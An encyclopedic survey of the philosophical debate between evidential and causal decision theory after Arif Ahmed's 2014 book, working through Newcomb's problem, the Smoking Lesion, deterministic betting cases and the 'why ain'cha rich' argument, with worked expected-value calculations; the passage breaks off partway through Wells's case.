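# The revival of evidential decision theory in philosophy after Arif Ahmed, 2014 to 2021

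## Causal and evidential decision theory before 2014

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when she does not know how things will turn out. In most versions, she gives each possible outcome of an act a number for how much she wants it (its utility), weights that number by how probable the outcome is if she performs the act, adds up the results, and picks the act with the highest total. But "how probable the outcome is if she performs the act" can mean two things. In evidential decision theory (EDT), it means the probability of the outcome given the news that she performs the act, so she should choose the act with the highest expected value conditional on her performing it. In causal decision theory (CDT), she should choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot influence.

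The two rules agree in nearly all everyday choices. They disagree when an act is evidence of something it does nothing to cause. Most philosophers who distinguish the two theories favor CDT, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes as the prevailing form of decision theory. Arif Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014) reopened the case for EDT in a debate that had by then run for 45 years, mostly over a few imaginary cases.

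### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick published the first of these cases in 1969 and named it after its inventor, the physicist William Newcomb. You face a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A reliable predictor has already guessed your choice, and it put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it expected you to one-box. You know all of this, and nothing you do now can change what is in the boxes.

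| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose that the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make, and that you value money in proportion to its amount. An evidentialist (a defender of EDT) treats her choice as evidence about the prediction. If she one-boxes, the million is there with probability 0.99, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If she two-boxes, that probability is only 0.01, so two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. She therefore takes one box.

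Because the choice cannot affect the contents of the opaque box, a causalist (a defender of CDT) uses the same credence, or degree of belief, *p* that the box is full when she evaluates either act. One-boxing is then worth *p* × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth *p* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000, or *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore worth exactly $1,000 more whatever *p* is, so she can decide without knowing *p*.

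The conflict arises even when the predictor is barely better than chance, since with these payoffs an evidentialist one-boxes once its accuracy passes 50.05%. Some philosophers hold that one-boxing is clearly rational if the predictor is perfect, because the choice is then between a million and a thousand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that causalists deny this because the one-boxer, though certain to get the million, would still have done better by taking both boxes.

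### The two formulas

Richard Jeffrey gave the evidential rule its standard form in 1965. Divide the ways the world might be into states *S*, exactly one of which obtains. The value of an act *A* is

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A & S)

where u(A & S) is the utility of doing *A* in state *S*, and P(S | A) is the probability of the state conditional on the act, defined as P(S & A) / P(A). V measures how welcome it would be to learn that you had done *A*, and writers on the subject often call it news value. Ahmed, in *Evidential Decision Theory*, an introduction published in 2021, puts the whole rule in one line: "Do what you most want to learn that you will do."

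CDT has several formulations, and they give the same advice when a case meets their background assumptions. David Lewis's version of 1981 is the easiest to set beside Jeffrey's. Lewis divides the possibilities into dependency hypotheses. A dependency hypothesis spells out in full detail which of the things that matter to the agent her present act would influence, and in what way, and which it would leave as they are. Writing *K* for these hypotheses, the expected utility of an act is

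U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(K & A)

Only two dependency hypotheses matter in Newcomb's problem. One is that the opaque box would be full whichever act you chose, and the other is that it would be empty whichever act you chose.

An evidentialist can also use Lewis's hypotheses as her states. Her formula then differs from his only in how it weights each *K*. She uses P(K | A), the probability of *K* given the act, while he uses P(K), its probability before any act. The dispute is over which weight to use. Because the causalist's weights are the same for every act, a correlation between what you do and how the world already is cannot affect his ranking.

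### Two readings of dominance

Two-boxers often give a shorter argument that needs no formula. Whatever the predictor did, the two boxes together contain $1,000 more than the opaque box alone, so one should take both. This argument relies on dominance, the principle that an act is irrational if another act does better in every relevant state of the world.

The dominance principle cannot be accepted without some restriction. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a student is deciding whether to study for an exam. Studying is wasted effort if she is going to pass, and also if she is going to fail. By unrestricted dominance, she should therefore not study. This reasoning is mistaken because studying makes her more likely to pass. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* accordingly requires that the states in an adequate decision table be independent of the acts.

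Evidentialists and causalists disagree about what "independent" means. Evidentialists require evidential independence, meaning that the act must not change the probability of the states, so P(S | A) = P(S) for every act and state. When that holds, Jeffrey's formula uses the same weights for every act, and an act that does better in every state must rank higher. Causalists require causal independence, meaning that the act must have no influence on which state obtains. The student's case fails both tests, so the two theories agree about it. In Newcomb's problem, the contents of the box are causally but not evidentially independent of the choice, so only causalists can use dominance there.

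Newcomb's problem can also be described using states that are evidentially independent of the act but causally dependent on it. Let the states be "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong". Their probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01 whichever act you choose, but your act affects which state is actual. If the box is full, for example, taking only that box makes the prediction right. Neither act does better in both states, and weighting the payoffs by 0.99 and 0.01 yields the evidentialist's expected values of $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. The causalist replies that these are the wrong states to hold fixed. An evidentialist who one-boxes is therefore not rejecting dominance, and accusing her of ignoring it already assumes the causal reading.

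### Why most philosophers left EDT

Newcomb's problem involves a strange machine and a lot of money, and intuitions about it differ. Medical cases with the same structure gave causalists stronger support. *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (Egan 2005, a draft of an article published in 2007) gives a standard version, the Smoking Lesion. Susan is deciding whether to smoke. In her world, smoking correlates strongly with lung cancer, but only because some people have a condition that tends to cause both. Among people with the condition, smokers get cancer no more often than nonsmokers, and the same is true among people without it. Susan would rather smoke than not, whether or not she gets cancer.

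Suppose that smoking is worth 1 to Susan and cancer −100, and that 20% of smokers get cancer against 2% of non-smokers. Smoking then has a news value of 1 − 20 = −19, and abstaining has a news value of −2. An evidentialist who applies the formula to these figures abstains. A causalist smokes, because abstaining would not lower Susan's chance of cancer, whatever it is, and smoking adds 1. The case was already well known by 1983, when *Rational Decision Theory*, a dissertation on the foundations of CDT, listed "Fisher's smoking gene problem" beside Newcomb's among the well-known causal counterexamples to theories like Jeffrey's.

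Egan finds it clear that Susan should smoke, and reports that this kind of reasoning converted many philosophers to CDT, including Egan. Lewis (1988), in *Causal decision theory*, a reprint of the 1981 article, objects to EDT as a general policy, charging that it "commends an irrational policy of managing the news". On this view, if Susan follows EDT, she gives up something she enjoys to get good news about a condition she cannot affect.

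The charge is a weaker argument than its fame suggests. It describes what evidentialists do in a way that makes it sound foolish, but an evidentialist can accept the description and ask what else a decision-maker has to go on. She can add that causalists have an awkward commitment too. The chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* points out that defenders of CDT must hold that rational agents sometimes choose an undesirable act when a more desirable one was available. Lewis called the noncausal theory simple and elegant, and granted that many philosophers who understood the issues very well disagreed about which choice in a Newcomb problem is rational.

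The Smoking Lesion was a more influential objection than the slogan. Some evidentialists answered it with the tickle defence, which holds that if an agent already knows her own desires and beliefs, the act they lead to gives her no further evidence that she has the lesion. Others defended one-boxing in Newcomb's problem on the grounds that one-boxers end up richer. Neither reply persuaded most philosophers.

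### The strain on CDT

CDT had its own difficulty from early on. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who did much to establish the theory, published the problem in 1978 under the name *Death in Damascus*. A man in Damascus learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. He can stay or ride to Aleppo. Death works from an appointment book, written weeks ahead from highly reliable predictions, and the man dies if and only if he is in the city listed for him.

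Let survival be worth 1 and death 0, and let *d* be the man's credence that the book lists him for Damascus. By the causal formula, going to Aleppo is worth *d* and staying is worth 1 − *d*. If he settles on Aleppo, that decision is strong evidence that the book lists him for Aleppo, so *d* drops to nearly zero and staying looks far better. If he then settles on staying, *d* climbs and Aleppo looks better, so each decision gives him a reason to reverse it. The evidentialist avoids this problem because she regards the two cities as about equally bad, and could choose between them on a minor consideration such as the cost of travel.

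Causalists could accept this for a while, because the case is symmetrical and it is hard to say that CDT picks the wrong city. Many analysed it using the notion of ratifiability from Jeffrey's later work. An option is ratifiable if it still comes out best on the supposition that you have chosen it. Neither city is ratifiable, but tossing a coin is, provided Death cannot predict the toss.

Egan then gave an asymmetric case, the Psychopath Button. Paul can press a button that will kill all psychopaths. He would much prefer a world without psychopaths, but he is quite confident that only a psychopath would press the button, and he very strongly prefers living among psychopaths to dying. Suppose that pressing is worth 10 if Paul is not a psychopath and −100 if he is, and that not pressing is worth 0. Before deciding, Paul puts the chance that he is a psychopath at 1%, but he thinks 90% of people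 who press are psychopaths. By the causal formula, pressing is worth 0.01 × (−100) + 0.99 × 10 = 8.9, so a causalist would press. Conditional on pressing, the expected value is 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 10 = −89.

Egan reports that almost everyone thinks pressing would be irrational. Intuitions are less uniform about a companion case, the Murder Lesion, in which the same brain lesion causes people to attempt murder and to miss. Egan also describes cases with oracles. If an infallible oracle announces that a rabid dog will bite you, you should get vaccinated and wear thick clothes, and it would be pointless to poison the neighbours' dogs. But a causalist who weighs her options by what she believed about their effects before taking the prophecy into account may choose to poison the dogs. In each case CDT seems to give a wrong answer because it gives no weight to what an act indicates, the same feature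 that gave the right answer for Susan. Egan judged the problems of both CDT and EDT fatal and had no third theory to offer.

Two causalists, Frank Arntzenius in 2008 and James Joyce in 2012, answered that Paul has stopped thinking too early. On their view, the figure of 8.9 is only a first step. It should make Paul somewhat more inclined to press, and that inclination is itself evidence about what kind of person Paul is. A rational agent therefore raises her credence that she is a psychopath, recalculates the values, adjusts her inclination, and repeats the process until nothing changes. With the numbers above, pressing is worth 10 − 110*q*, where *q* is Paul's credence in being a psychopath. That equals zero, the value of not pressing, when *q* is 1/11. If nobody who refrains is a psychopath, *q* reaches 1/11 when Paul's credence in pressing is about 10%, and deliberation stops there. Joyce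 (2012) treats the Murder Lesion with payoffs of 10 for shooting without the lesion, −30 for shooting with it, and 0 for not shooting. The two acts then tie when the agent's credence in having the lesion is one quarter.

This avoids the plain instruction to press, but the result is odd. Deliberation ends in a set of probabilities that leaves the options exactly tied, so the calculation gives Paul no reason to leave the button alone. He may also regret whichever act follows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arntzenius counts such regret against the rationality of the act and Joyce does not. Ahmed and Ralph Wedgwood rejected both accounts because they held that deliberation ought to settle on an act.

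### Ahmed and the aim of the 2014 book

Ahmed, an evidentialist, did not welcome Egan's cases, even though EDT gives the popular verdict on the button without any of this machinery. In *Smokers and psychos*, Ahmed (2010) argued that Egan's cases added nothing to any existing case against CDT, and that if the familiar Newcomb cases had not already refuted it, Egan's did not either. Ahmed added in a 2012 paper that Egan's way of judging these cases condemns every available option when extended to certain others.

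Ahmed was then teaching philosophy at Cambridge, and came to the subject with an empiricist's suspicion of causation. The book's preface begins, "Causality is a pointless superstition", but Ahmed argues only for "pointless". He assumes that some things cause others, and asks whether beliefs about causes have any special role in deciding what to do. He argues that they have none, and that once an agent knows what her options are evidence for, further information about what they would cause should make no difference to her choice. He describes his argument as consisting largely of "schemes for extracting money from the people who think it does."

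This reflects a view of the agent that Ahmed set out more fully in 2021. He holds that decision-making is as open to outside influence as digestion is, though people tend to think of a choice as acting on the world from outside it. In his view, only EDT fully accommodates this openness to influence.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz shares much of this outlook but remains a causalist. In *Reading Evidence, Decision and Causality*, he denies that CDT needs any special metaphysics of causation. The causalist can ask what would be the case if she were to choose one act or another, and leave open how to analyse "would". Schwarz concedes that EDT is conceptually simpler and counts that in its favour. But he also observes that little in the book depends on Ahmed's views about causation, because its argument rests mostly on particular cases in which the two theories appear to give different verdicts.

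## Ahmed's 2014 book and its cases against causal decision theory

Ahmed's argument relies heavily on particular cases because it starts from the claim that EDT is simpler. CDT requires beliefs about causal influence that EDT does not, and Ahmed thinks only better advice could justify this requirement. The causal information makes no difference where the two theories agree, and the causalist gains nothing from it where they disagree but EDT's advice is at least as good. To justify the requirement, CDT must therefore give better advice in at least one case. Ahmed thinks Newcomb's problem alone cannot show that it does, because intuitions about the problem are divided and nobody has experience of anything like it. He looks for a case where CDT does better, first among everyday cases from medicine, economics and psychology, and then among deterministic and quantum-mechanical ones.

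### The tickle defence

The Smoking Lesion was the causalists' best everyday case, and Ahmed answers it with the tickle defence. Huttegger's *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* credits this defence to Richard Jeffrey and Ellery Eells. Ahmed's version has two premises. The first, mental causation, is that the lesion makes Susan smoke only by acting on the desires and beliefs she has before she decides. The second, transparency, is that Susan already knows enough about those desires and beliefs that her choice gives her no further evidence about them. Together, these imply that her choice gives her no evidence about the lesion.

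Suppose that the lesion causes a craving and the craving causes smoking. Susan notices the craving, which is bad news, before she decides whether to smoke. Among people with her craving, those who smoke have the lesion no more often than those who abstain. The population figures of 20% and 2% no longer apply to her, because they mix people who have the craving with people who do not. If 15% of people with her craving get cancer whether or not they smoke, and smoking is worth 1 and cancer −100 as before, smoking has a news value of −14 and abstaining −15. An evidentialist in her position therefore smokes, as a causalist would.

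The first premise fails if the lesion acts on deliberation itself, for example by making people more receptive to one style of reasoning about choices. Susan could then know all her desires and still learn something about the lesion from the conclusion she reaches, and EDT could again imply that she should abstain. Ahmed answers that a realistic lesion would work through desire, as addictive drugs do. Bas van Fraassen suggested a lesion that acts even later, by affecting whether an intention to smoke leads to smoking. Ahmed replies that Susan's real options are then trying to smoke and not trying, and that trying is no evidence of the lesion. Schwarz accepts that reply in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*.

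Schwarz is more worried about transparency. Ahmed suggests that an agent who did not know her own desires could not apply a decision rule. But a decision theory requires only that her act be best by her actual desires and beliefs, and Schwarz points out that she can meet this requirement without knowing any of them. He describes a gene that causes both cancer and a desire to smoke so strong that its carriers would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither. Other people want to smoke a little at most. You lack the gene but do not know it. Refraining would be excellent news, because it would indicate that you lack the gene, so EDT tells you to refrain, while CDT tells you to smoke.

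Ahmed also gives an argument that assumes less self-knowledge. If you know that smoking is bad news and refrain for that reason, you learn only that you reason like an evidentialist, which tells you nothing about whether you have the gene. But in Schwarz's case you do not know whether smoking is bad news for you, because you do not know how much you want to smoke. Schwarz is not fully convinced that his case is coherent. If it is, the tickle defence protects EDT only when agents know their own desires fairly well, and it is hard to dismiss all other agents as unrealistic.

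### The Prisoners' Dilemma

Ahmed accepts one kind of everyday case as a real Newcomb problem, the Prisoners' Dilemma between similar players, which David Lewis put forward in 1979. In this dilemma, Alice and Bob cannot see each other. Each can take or leave $1,000, and each receives $1,000,000 if and only if the other leaves theirs.

| | Bob leaves his $1,000 | Bob takes his $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
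| Alice leaves hers | Alice gets $1,000,000 | Alice gets $0 |
| Alice takes hers | Alice gets $1,001,000 | Alice gets $1,000 |

Alice cannot influence Bob, so a causalist takes the money. But Alice may think that Bob resembles her, perhaps in how he reasons as well as in what he wants. The tickle defence does not remove this kind of evidence. Alice can know all her desires before she decides without knowing what her reasoning will lead her to choose, and when she finds out, she learns something about what Bob is likely to choose.

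Let *q* be the probability that Bob does whatever Alice does. Leaving the money has a news value of *q* × $1,000,000. Taking it has a news value of (1 − *q*) × $1,001,000 + *q* × $1,000, or $1,001,000 − *q* × $1,000,000. An evidentialist therefore cooperates by leaving the money when *q* × $2,000,000 exceeds $1,001,000, which happens when *q* is above 0.5005.

This calculation assumes that a match is equally likely whichever act Alice chooses. Without that assumption, the case for leaving the money requires only that her leaving it raise the probability that Bob leaves his by more than 0.1 percentage points, since a thousandth of the million is $1,000. Even a slight resemblance between Alice and Bob could therefore matter. Ahmed notes that people tend to treat their own choices as typical, which psychologists call the false consensus effect, and he argues that this need not be irrational.

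Since the theories now disagree about something that could happen, Ahmed can no longer rely on simplicity alone. He has to show that EDT gives better advice. The Prisoners' Dilemma is a poor test case for this because, as Schwarz observes, neither answer is obviously wrong.

Some philosophers doubt that there are any real Newcomb problems. The blog post *Against Newcomb* (2025) credits José Luis Bermúdez with showing that Newcomb's problem, as Ahmed construes it, is not a decision problem. There is a real difficulty if Alice is certain that Bob will match her, because two of the four outcomes in the table then cannot occur, and it is unclear why her deliberation should include them. But if the probability of a match is only 51%, all four outcomes remain possible, and an evidentialist still cooperates.

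Schwarz adds that you face a Newcomb problem as long as you believe someone has predicted your choice. He imagines telling a subject that she made the same choice yesterday, that a pill has erased her memory of it, and that yesterday's choice determined what is in the box today. He thinks many people who had seen this work on others would give the story a credence above 0.8.

### Betting on the Past

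Ahmed's strongest attack targets causalists who are also soft determinists, meaning they think that the past and the laws of nature together settle everything they do, but that they still act freely. It uses no predictor and no similar player. In Betting on the Past, Bob has written a proposition P on a slip of paper, and Alice must choose between two bets on it. P is true if and only if the world was once in a state that causes Alice to take Bet 2 now.

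| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +$10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 | +$1 | −$10 |

Alice knows in advance that if she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1, and that if she takes Bet 1, P is false and she loses $1. Under EDT, Bet 2 has a value of 1 and Bet 1 has a value of −1, so an evidentialist takes Bet 2.

Nothing Alice does now can affect the past, so a causalist uses the same credence *p* in P for both bets. Bet 1 is then worth 10*p* − (1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 1, and Bet 2 is worth *p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 11*p* − 10. Bet 1 is better by $9 whatever *p* is, so the causalist takes it, even though she knows she will lose it.

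This happens because Alice gives weight to winning $10, which would require P to be true while she takes Bet 1. Ahmed (2010), in *Causal Decision Theory Is False*, explains this using Lewis's account of what would happen if someone acted differently. On that account, the past stays the same until just before the act, when a small miracle (a local breach of the actual laws) makes the different act possible. Alice can therefore win the $10 only if the laws fail. Ahmed concludes that Bet 1 amounts to staking $1 at 10 to 1 that the laws of nature will be broken in the next few minutes, even though she is certain they will not be.

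One could object that the table is misleading because two of its four outcomes are impossible. Ahmed answers that CDT itself gives those outcomes weight, so leaving them out means abandoning the theory. A causalist could instead say that Alice's act influences the distant past. But then all our acts would influence everything that determined them, and Ahmed doubts that such a view is still a theory of causation.

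Giving up determinism does not remove the problem either. Suppose Alice is choosing between two bets on a past condition Q. Q has an 80% chance of being absent if she takes the first bet and an 80% chance of being present if she takes the second. The first bet pays +$3 if Q is present and −$1 if not, while the second pays +$1 if Q is present and −$3 if not. The first bet loses 20 cents on average and the second gains 20 cents, but a causalist values the first at $2 more because it pays $2 more whether or not Q is present.

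The bets have the same structure as Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, where many causalists willingly two-box. Ahmed replies that everyone he tried the bets on, in seminars and in pubs, preferred Bet 2. The causalists among them disputed only the claim that CDT recommends Bet 1. He adds that only an odd sort of person would believe in a supernatural predictor, whereas "some of my best friends are soft determinists".

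### Betting on the Laws

In the second case, which Ahmed first published in 2013, Alice is very confident that L, a deterministic system of laws, is true. She must affirm or deny L in print, and she cares only about saying something true, valuing a truth at 1 and a falsehood at 0. It seems obvious that she should affirm L, and an evidentialist does so, since neither act is evidence against L.

A causalist again holds the past fixed, and this time the laws would have to be different if Alice chose differently. Suppose that L is true and Alice affirms it. L and the past together guarantee that she affirms it, so if she had denied it given the same past, L would have been false and her denial true.

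| How things actually are | Value if she were to affirm | Value if she were to deny |
|---|---|---|
| L is true and she affirms | 1 | 1 |
| L is true and she denies | 0 | 0 |
| L is false | 0 | 1 |

By this reckoning, denying L never does worse than affirming it, and does better if L is false. So however confident Alice is in L, CDT gives her no reason to affirm it, and any doubt gives her a reason to deny it. Ahmed (2013), in *Causal Decision Theory: A Counterexample*, argues that the only way to avoid this result is to change CDT so that it implies incompatibilism, the view that freedom and determinism exclude each other.

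The general difficulty is that a causalist wants to hold fixed everything outside her influence, including the past and the laws, but under determinism these together entail what she does. She therefore cannot hold both fixed while she considers doing something else. Cian Dorr proposed keeping the laws fixed and letting the past vary slightly. CDT then gives Ahmed's verdict in both cases, but it has trouble with others. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* (2023), rewords the bet to concern what the laws are, given the actual past, and the revised theory again recommends the sure loss.

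The intuition that Ahmed uses against CDT in Betting on the Laws also counts against his own theory, EDT, in a case from Schwarz's *Decision-making under determinism* (2014). An agent must affirm or deny a conjunction of the laws and a past state, which together entail that she affirms it. Suppose she is 95% sure of the conjunction and 96% sure that she will affirm it. If she denies it, it must be false, so her denial is certain to be true. If she affirms it, the probability that she speaks truly is 0.95/0.96, or about 99%. An evidentialist therefore denies something she has excellent reason to believe.

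### Can a causalist keep two-boxing?

The reply that requires the least revision to CDT is to accept Bet 1. In a review of Ahmed's book, Paul Weirich (2015) points out that taking Bet 1 does indicate that P is false, but that if P is false, Alice would have lost $10 by taking Bet 2, so she minimises her loss. This reply fully preserves two-boxing, but its defenders must justify taking a certain loss when a certain gain was available.

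Schwarz, in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, thinks that Betting on the Past is less damaging to CDT than it looks. If Bob settles the bets by watching which one Alice takes, her payoff depends on her act, and CDT agrees that she should take Bet 2. People in Ahmed's survey of seminars and pubs may have been judging a bet of this kind, on their own behaviour, which weakens the survey as evidence against CDT. To avoid this problem, Schwarz describes an agent who strongly wants the remote past to have been of a kind that, given certain laws, entails that she lowers her hand, but who also enjoys raising it. He is inclined to say that she should raise it, just as one should two-box in Newcomb's problem. This response does not help with Betting on the Laws, where Schwarz shares Ahmed's intuition and sees the real challenge to CDT. He tentatively concludes that in both cases there is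 no fact about what the agent should do.

Howard Sobel and James Joyce had already argued that deterministic cases of this kind are not real decisions. Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, object that we can still give sensible advice in them. In one of their examples, the first act yields 0, −100 or 200 in three states, and the second yields 100, 0 or 0. The first state determines that the agent takes the second act, and the other two determine that she takes the first. Someone nearly certain of the second state should take the second act, and someone nearly certain of the third state should take the first. Telling them both that they face no decision ignores what they disagree about.

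Under Sandgren and Williamson's proposal, selective causal decision theory, the agent strikes out any outcome that she knows would break the laws of nature. For each act, she then rescales her credences over the remaining states and calculates expected utility as a causalist would. In Betting on the Past, she strikes out winning $10 and losing $10. The remaining outcomes are losing $1 on Bet 1 and winning $1 on Bet 2, so she takes Bet 2. In an ordinary Newcomb problem, a determinist knows that some outcomes would break the laws but not which ones, so she strikes out nothing and two-boxes.

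A problem arises when the agent is only 99% sure that an outcome would break the laws of nature. Sandgren and Williamson consider requiring certainty, high credence or knowledge before she may exclude the outcome, but do not choose between them. If they require certainty, their theory recommends Bet 1 again whenever she has even a 1% doubt.

Solomon (2022), in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, grants that Sandgren and Williamson's proposal handles Ahmed's cases and lets determinists deliberate, but doubts that it secures two-boxing in every Newcomb problem. One likely source of trouble is how the agent describes the states. A determinist in Newcomb's problem might use states detailed enough to include what the past determines her to do. If she then rules out the impossible outcomes, each act is left with only the states that determine it. Her rescaled credences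 match the evidentialist's, so she one-boxes. Sandgren and Williamson avoid this by using coarser states when the payoffs do not depend on what the laws determine, so two-boxing depends on a rule about how to describe the problem.

Kment gives up universal two-boxing. On Kment's theory, the agent holds fixed all the facts her decision does not affect, including both the past and the laws, and evaluates each act on the assumption that those facts allow it. Let *d* be her credence, on that assumption, that those facts settle whether she does the act. The act's value is then

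U(A) = *d* × (its evidential value if they settle it) + (1 − *d*) × (its causal value if they do not)

Someone certain that the past and the laws determine her choice follows EDT and one-boxes, while someone certain that they do not follows CDT and two-boxes. Kment says that for everyone in between, the answer depends on the details. Suppose that the predictor is 99% reliable when the choice is determined, and that the agent's credence *d* that it is determined is the same for both acts. One-boxing then gains *d* × $979,000 from the possibility that her choice is determined and loses (1 − *d*) × $1,000 from the possibility that it is not, so it is better once *d* exceeds about 0.1%. A causalist who takes determinism at all seriously would therefore have to give up two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, the case that led her to accept CDT.

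Kment's theory does not always support Ahmed either. In one version of Betting on the Laws, the agent is 60% confident that L is true and determines that she denies it, 10% confident that L is true and determines that she affirms it, and 30% confident that L is false and her choice is undetermined. Affirming is then worth 0.1/0.4, or one quarter, and denying is worth 0.3/0.9, or one third, so on Kment's theory she should deny L even though she thinks it is 70% likely to be true. Kment finds this plausible on reflection, but many readers will disagree.

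Adam Elga, in *Confession of a causal decision theorist* (2022), proved that the conflict is not peculiar to Lewis's or any other single formulation of CDT. No theory that values an act by what to expect on the supposition that one performs it can require agents both to affirm well-supported deterministic laws and always to two-box. Causalists have responded by questioning the assumptions behind such results:

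- *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (2023), also by Williamson and Sandgren, adds impossible worlds to the standard account of counterfactuals, or else rewords the problem cases so that they refer rigidly to the actual world. Schwarz had asked in 2014 how an agent could assign a value to an outcome that contains a contradiction, and the first of these repairs has to answer him.
- J. Dmitri Gallow (2023) offers an account of counterfactuals on which, had you chosen differently, neither the laws nor the initial conditions of the universe would have been different.
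- Melissa Fusco (2024), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, rejects Elga's assumption that a causalist must revise the same starting credences by counterfactual supposition in both problems. Fusco uses the fact that, under CDT, the value of an act can change as the agent grows more confident that she will perform it.
- Calum McNamara, in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* (2024), defends a contextualist version of CDT.

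### A quantum-mechanical bet

Ahmed's last type of case does not depend on determinism. A source sends a pair of particles to two separate detectors, each with a three-setting switch and a display that reads "yes" or "no". The readings always agree when the two switches are on the same setting, and agree 25% of the time otherwise. Alice picks two different settings and bets either that the readings will agree, which pays 2, or that they will differ, which pays 1. EDT values the bet on difference at 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 and the bet on agreement at 0.25 × 2 = 0.5.

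Now suppose that neither detector's setting influences the other's reading or the state of the particles. A causalist then has to hold fixed what each detector would read on each setting. Equal settings always give equal readings, so both detectors must have the same fixed reading for each of the three settings. Only two readings are possible, so at least two of the three settings must share one. If the causalist treats the three pairs of different settings alike, she must therefore give agreement a probability of at least one third for each pair. She then values the bet on agreement at 2/3 or more and the bet on difference at 2/3 or less. She can endorse the bet on agreement even though she knows that it has the lower average return.

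The argument fails if the setting at one detector influences the particles' earlier state or what happens at the other detector, because a causalist may then use the observed 25%. Ahmed and Caulton (2014), in *Causal decision theory and EPR correlations*, find a conflict between CDT and the experimental statistics on three of eight hypotheses about the experiment. They extend the bet so that any credence above zero in one of those three is enough for a conflict. They concede that no conflict arises on any version of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics.

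## The dispute over which theory leaves its followers richer, 2014 to 2021

A causalist who takes the quantum bet on agreement knows that people who bet on difference earn more on average. The gap is far larger in Newcomb's problem, and evidentialists have long taunted two-boxers with the question "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Ahmed regards this as a strong argument for one-boxing. *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (Weatherson 2024) criticizes the version he published with Huw Price in 2012. Ahmed and Price argue that everyone can see that one-boxing has a higher average return than two-boxing, so one-boxing foreseeably does better and CDT commits people to the foreseeably worse option.

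### The opportunity reply

Causalists answer that one-boxers are rich because they had better opportunities. Someone who leaves with $1,000,000 chose between that and $1,001,000, while someone who leaves with $1,000 chose between that and nothing.

Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, supports this reply with a parallel case. An observer fills the opaque box for people who have blue eyes, and blue-eyed people happen to be the ones who usually take one box. They end up richer, but they should still take both boxes. An evidentialist agrees, because someone who knows her own eye colour learns nothing about the box from her choice. Newcomb's predictor might similarly use a brain scan and fill the box for people with a neural property that most one-boxers have. Wells thinks this predictor rewards the property just as the observer rewards blue eyes, so the one-boxers' wealth is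 no evidence that they chose well.

Ahmed grants that a two-boxer does the best she can with the boxes in front of her, but says this "looks beside the point". If people faced the problem repeatedly, those who took into account what would have happened if they had chosen differently would consistently do worse. In a 2019 paper, Ahmed also connects the dispute with Frankfurt cases, in which someone seems to act freely even though a bystander would stop her from choosing otherwise. He argues that anyone who relies on the opportunity reply must say that the agent still has certain opportunities in these cases.

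In *Why ain'cha rich?*, Schwarz traces the disagreement to what counts as facing the same choice. Ahmed compares people who have the same information when they choose, and among them one-boxers do better. Schwarz compares people for whom everything outside their control is the same, including the contents of the box, and among them two-boxers always do better by $1,000. He concedes that he cannot justify his comparison without assuming CDT, but thinks Ahmed cannot justify the other comparison without assuming EDT. This seems right about Newcomb's problem, so the argument from riches needs cases where the choice of comparison matters less.

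### Yankees v Red Sox

In 2008, Frank Arntzenius proposed a case in which EDT's followers seem to end up poorer. The Yankees win 90% of their games against the Red Sox, and you must bet on one team before each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before you choose, a perfect predictor tells you whether you will win your bet.

If you hear that you will win, the Red Sox bet is worth $2 under EDT and the Yankees bet is worth $1. If you hear that you will lose, they are worth −$1 and −$2. An evidentialist therefore always backs the Red Sox and averages 0.1 × $2 − 0.9 × $1 = −$0.70 a game. Arntzenius's causalist ignores the predictor, backs the Yankees, and averages +$0.70.

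Ahmed and Price replied that these averages use the wrong reference class, because they mix people who have heard good news with people who have heard bad news. Red Sox backers win more than Yankees backers among people who know they will win, and lose less among people who know they will lose. Before she hears the predictor, an evidentialist would prefer to back the Yankees too, so EDT never recommends the bet that she expects at the time to do worse.

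Schwarz objects that Ahmed uses "foreseeably" in a special sense. Ahmed measures an act's foreseeable return by its expected value conditional on the act and the agent's present evidence, which is what EDT tells her to maximise. His reply defends EDT against the case, but it also makes EDT a premise of the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument.

Wells rejects Arntzenius's case for a different reason. If a causalist hears that she will lose and expects to back the Yankees, she should expect the Yankees to lose, so CDT favours the Red Sox. She can count on her 70 cents only if she has no beliefs about how she will bet.

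### Wells's case and the answers to it

Wells's own case, published in the journal *Mind* in 2019, avoids this difficulty. A fair coin toss determines whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 bill. You can take the box for free or, pointlessly, pay $3,000 for it. After the toss, a predictor guesses which you will do and sets a light as follows.

| | Predictor expects you to take it free | Predictor expects you to pay |
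|---|---|---|
| Box holds the cheque | Light on | A second coin decides |
| Box holds the bill | A second coin decides | Light off |

You may look at the light before you choose, or pay $2,000 to avoid seeing it.

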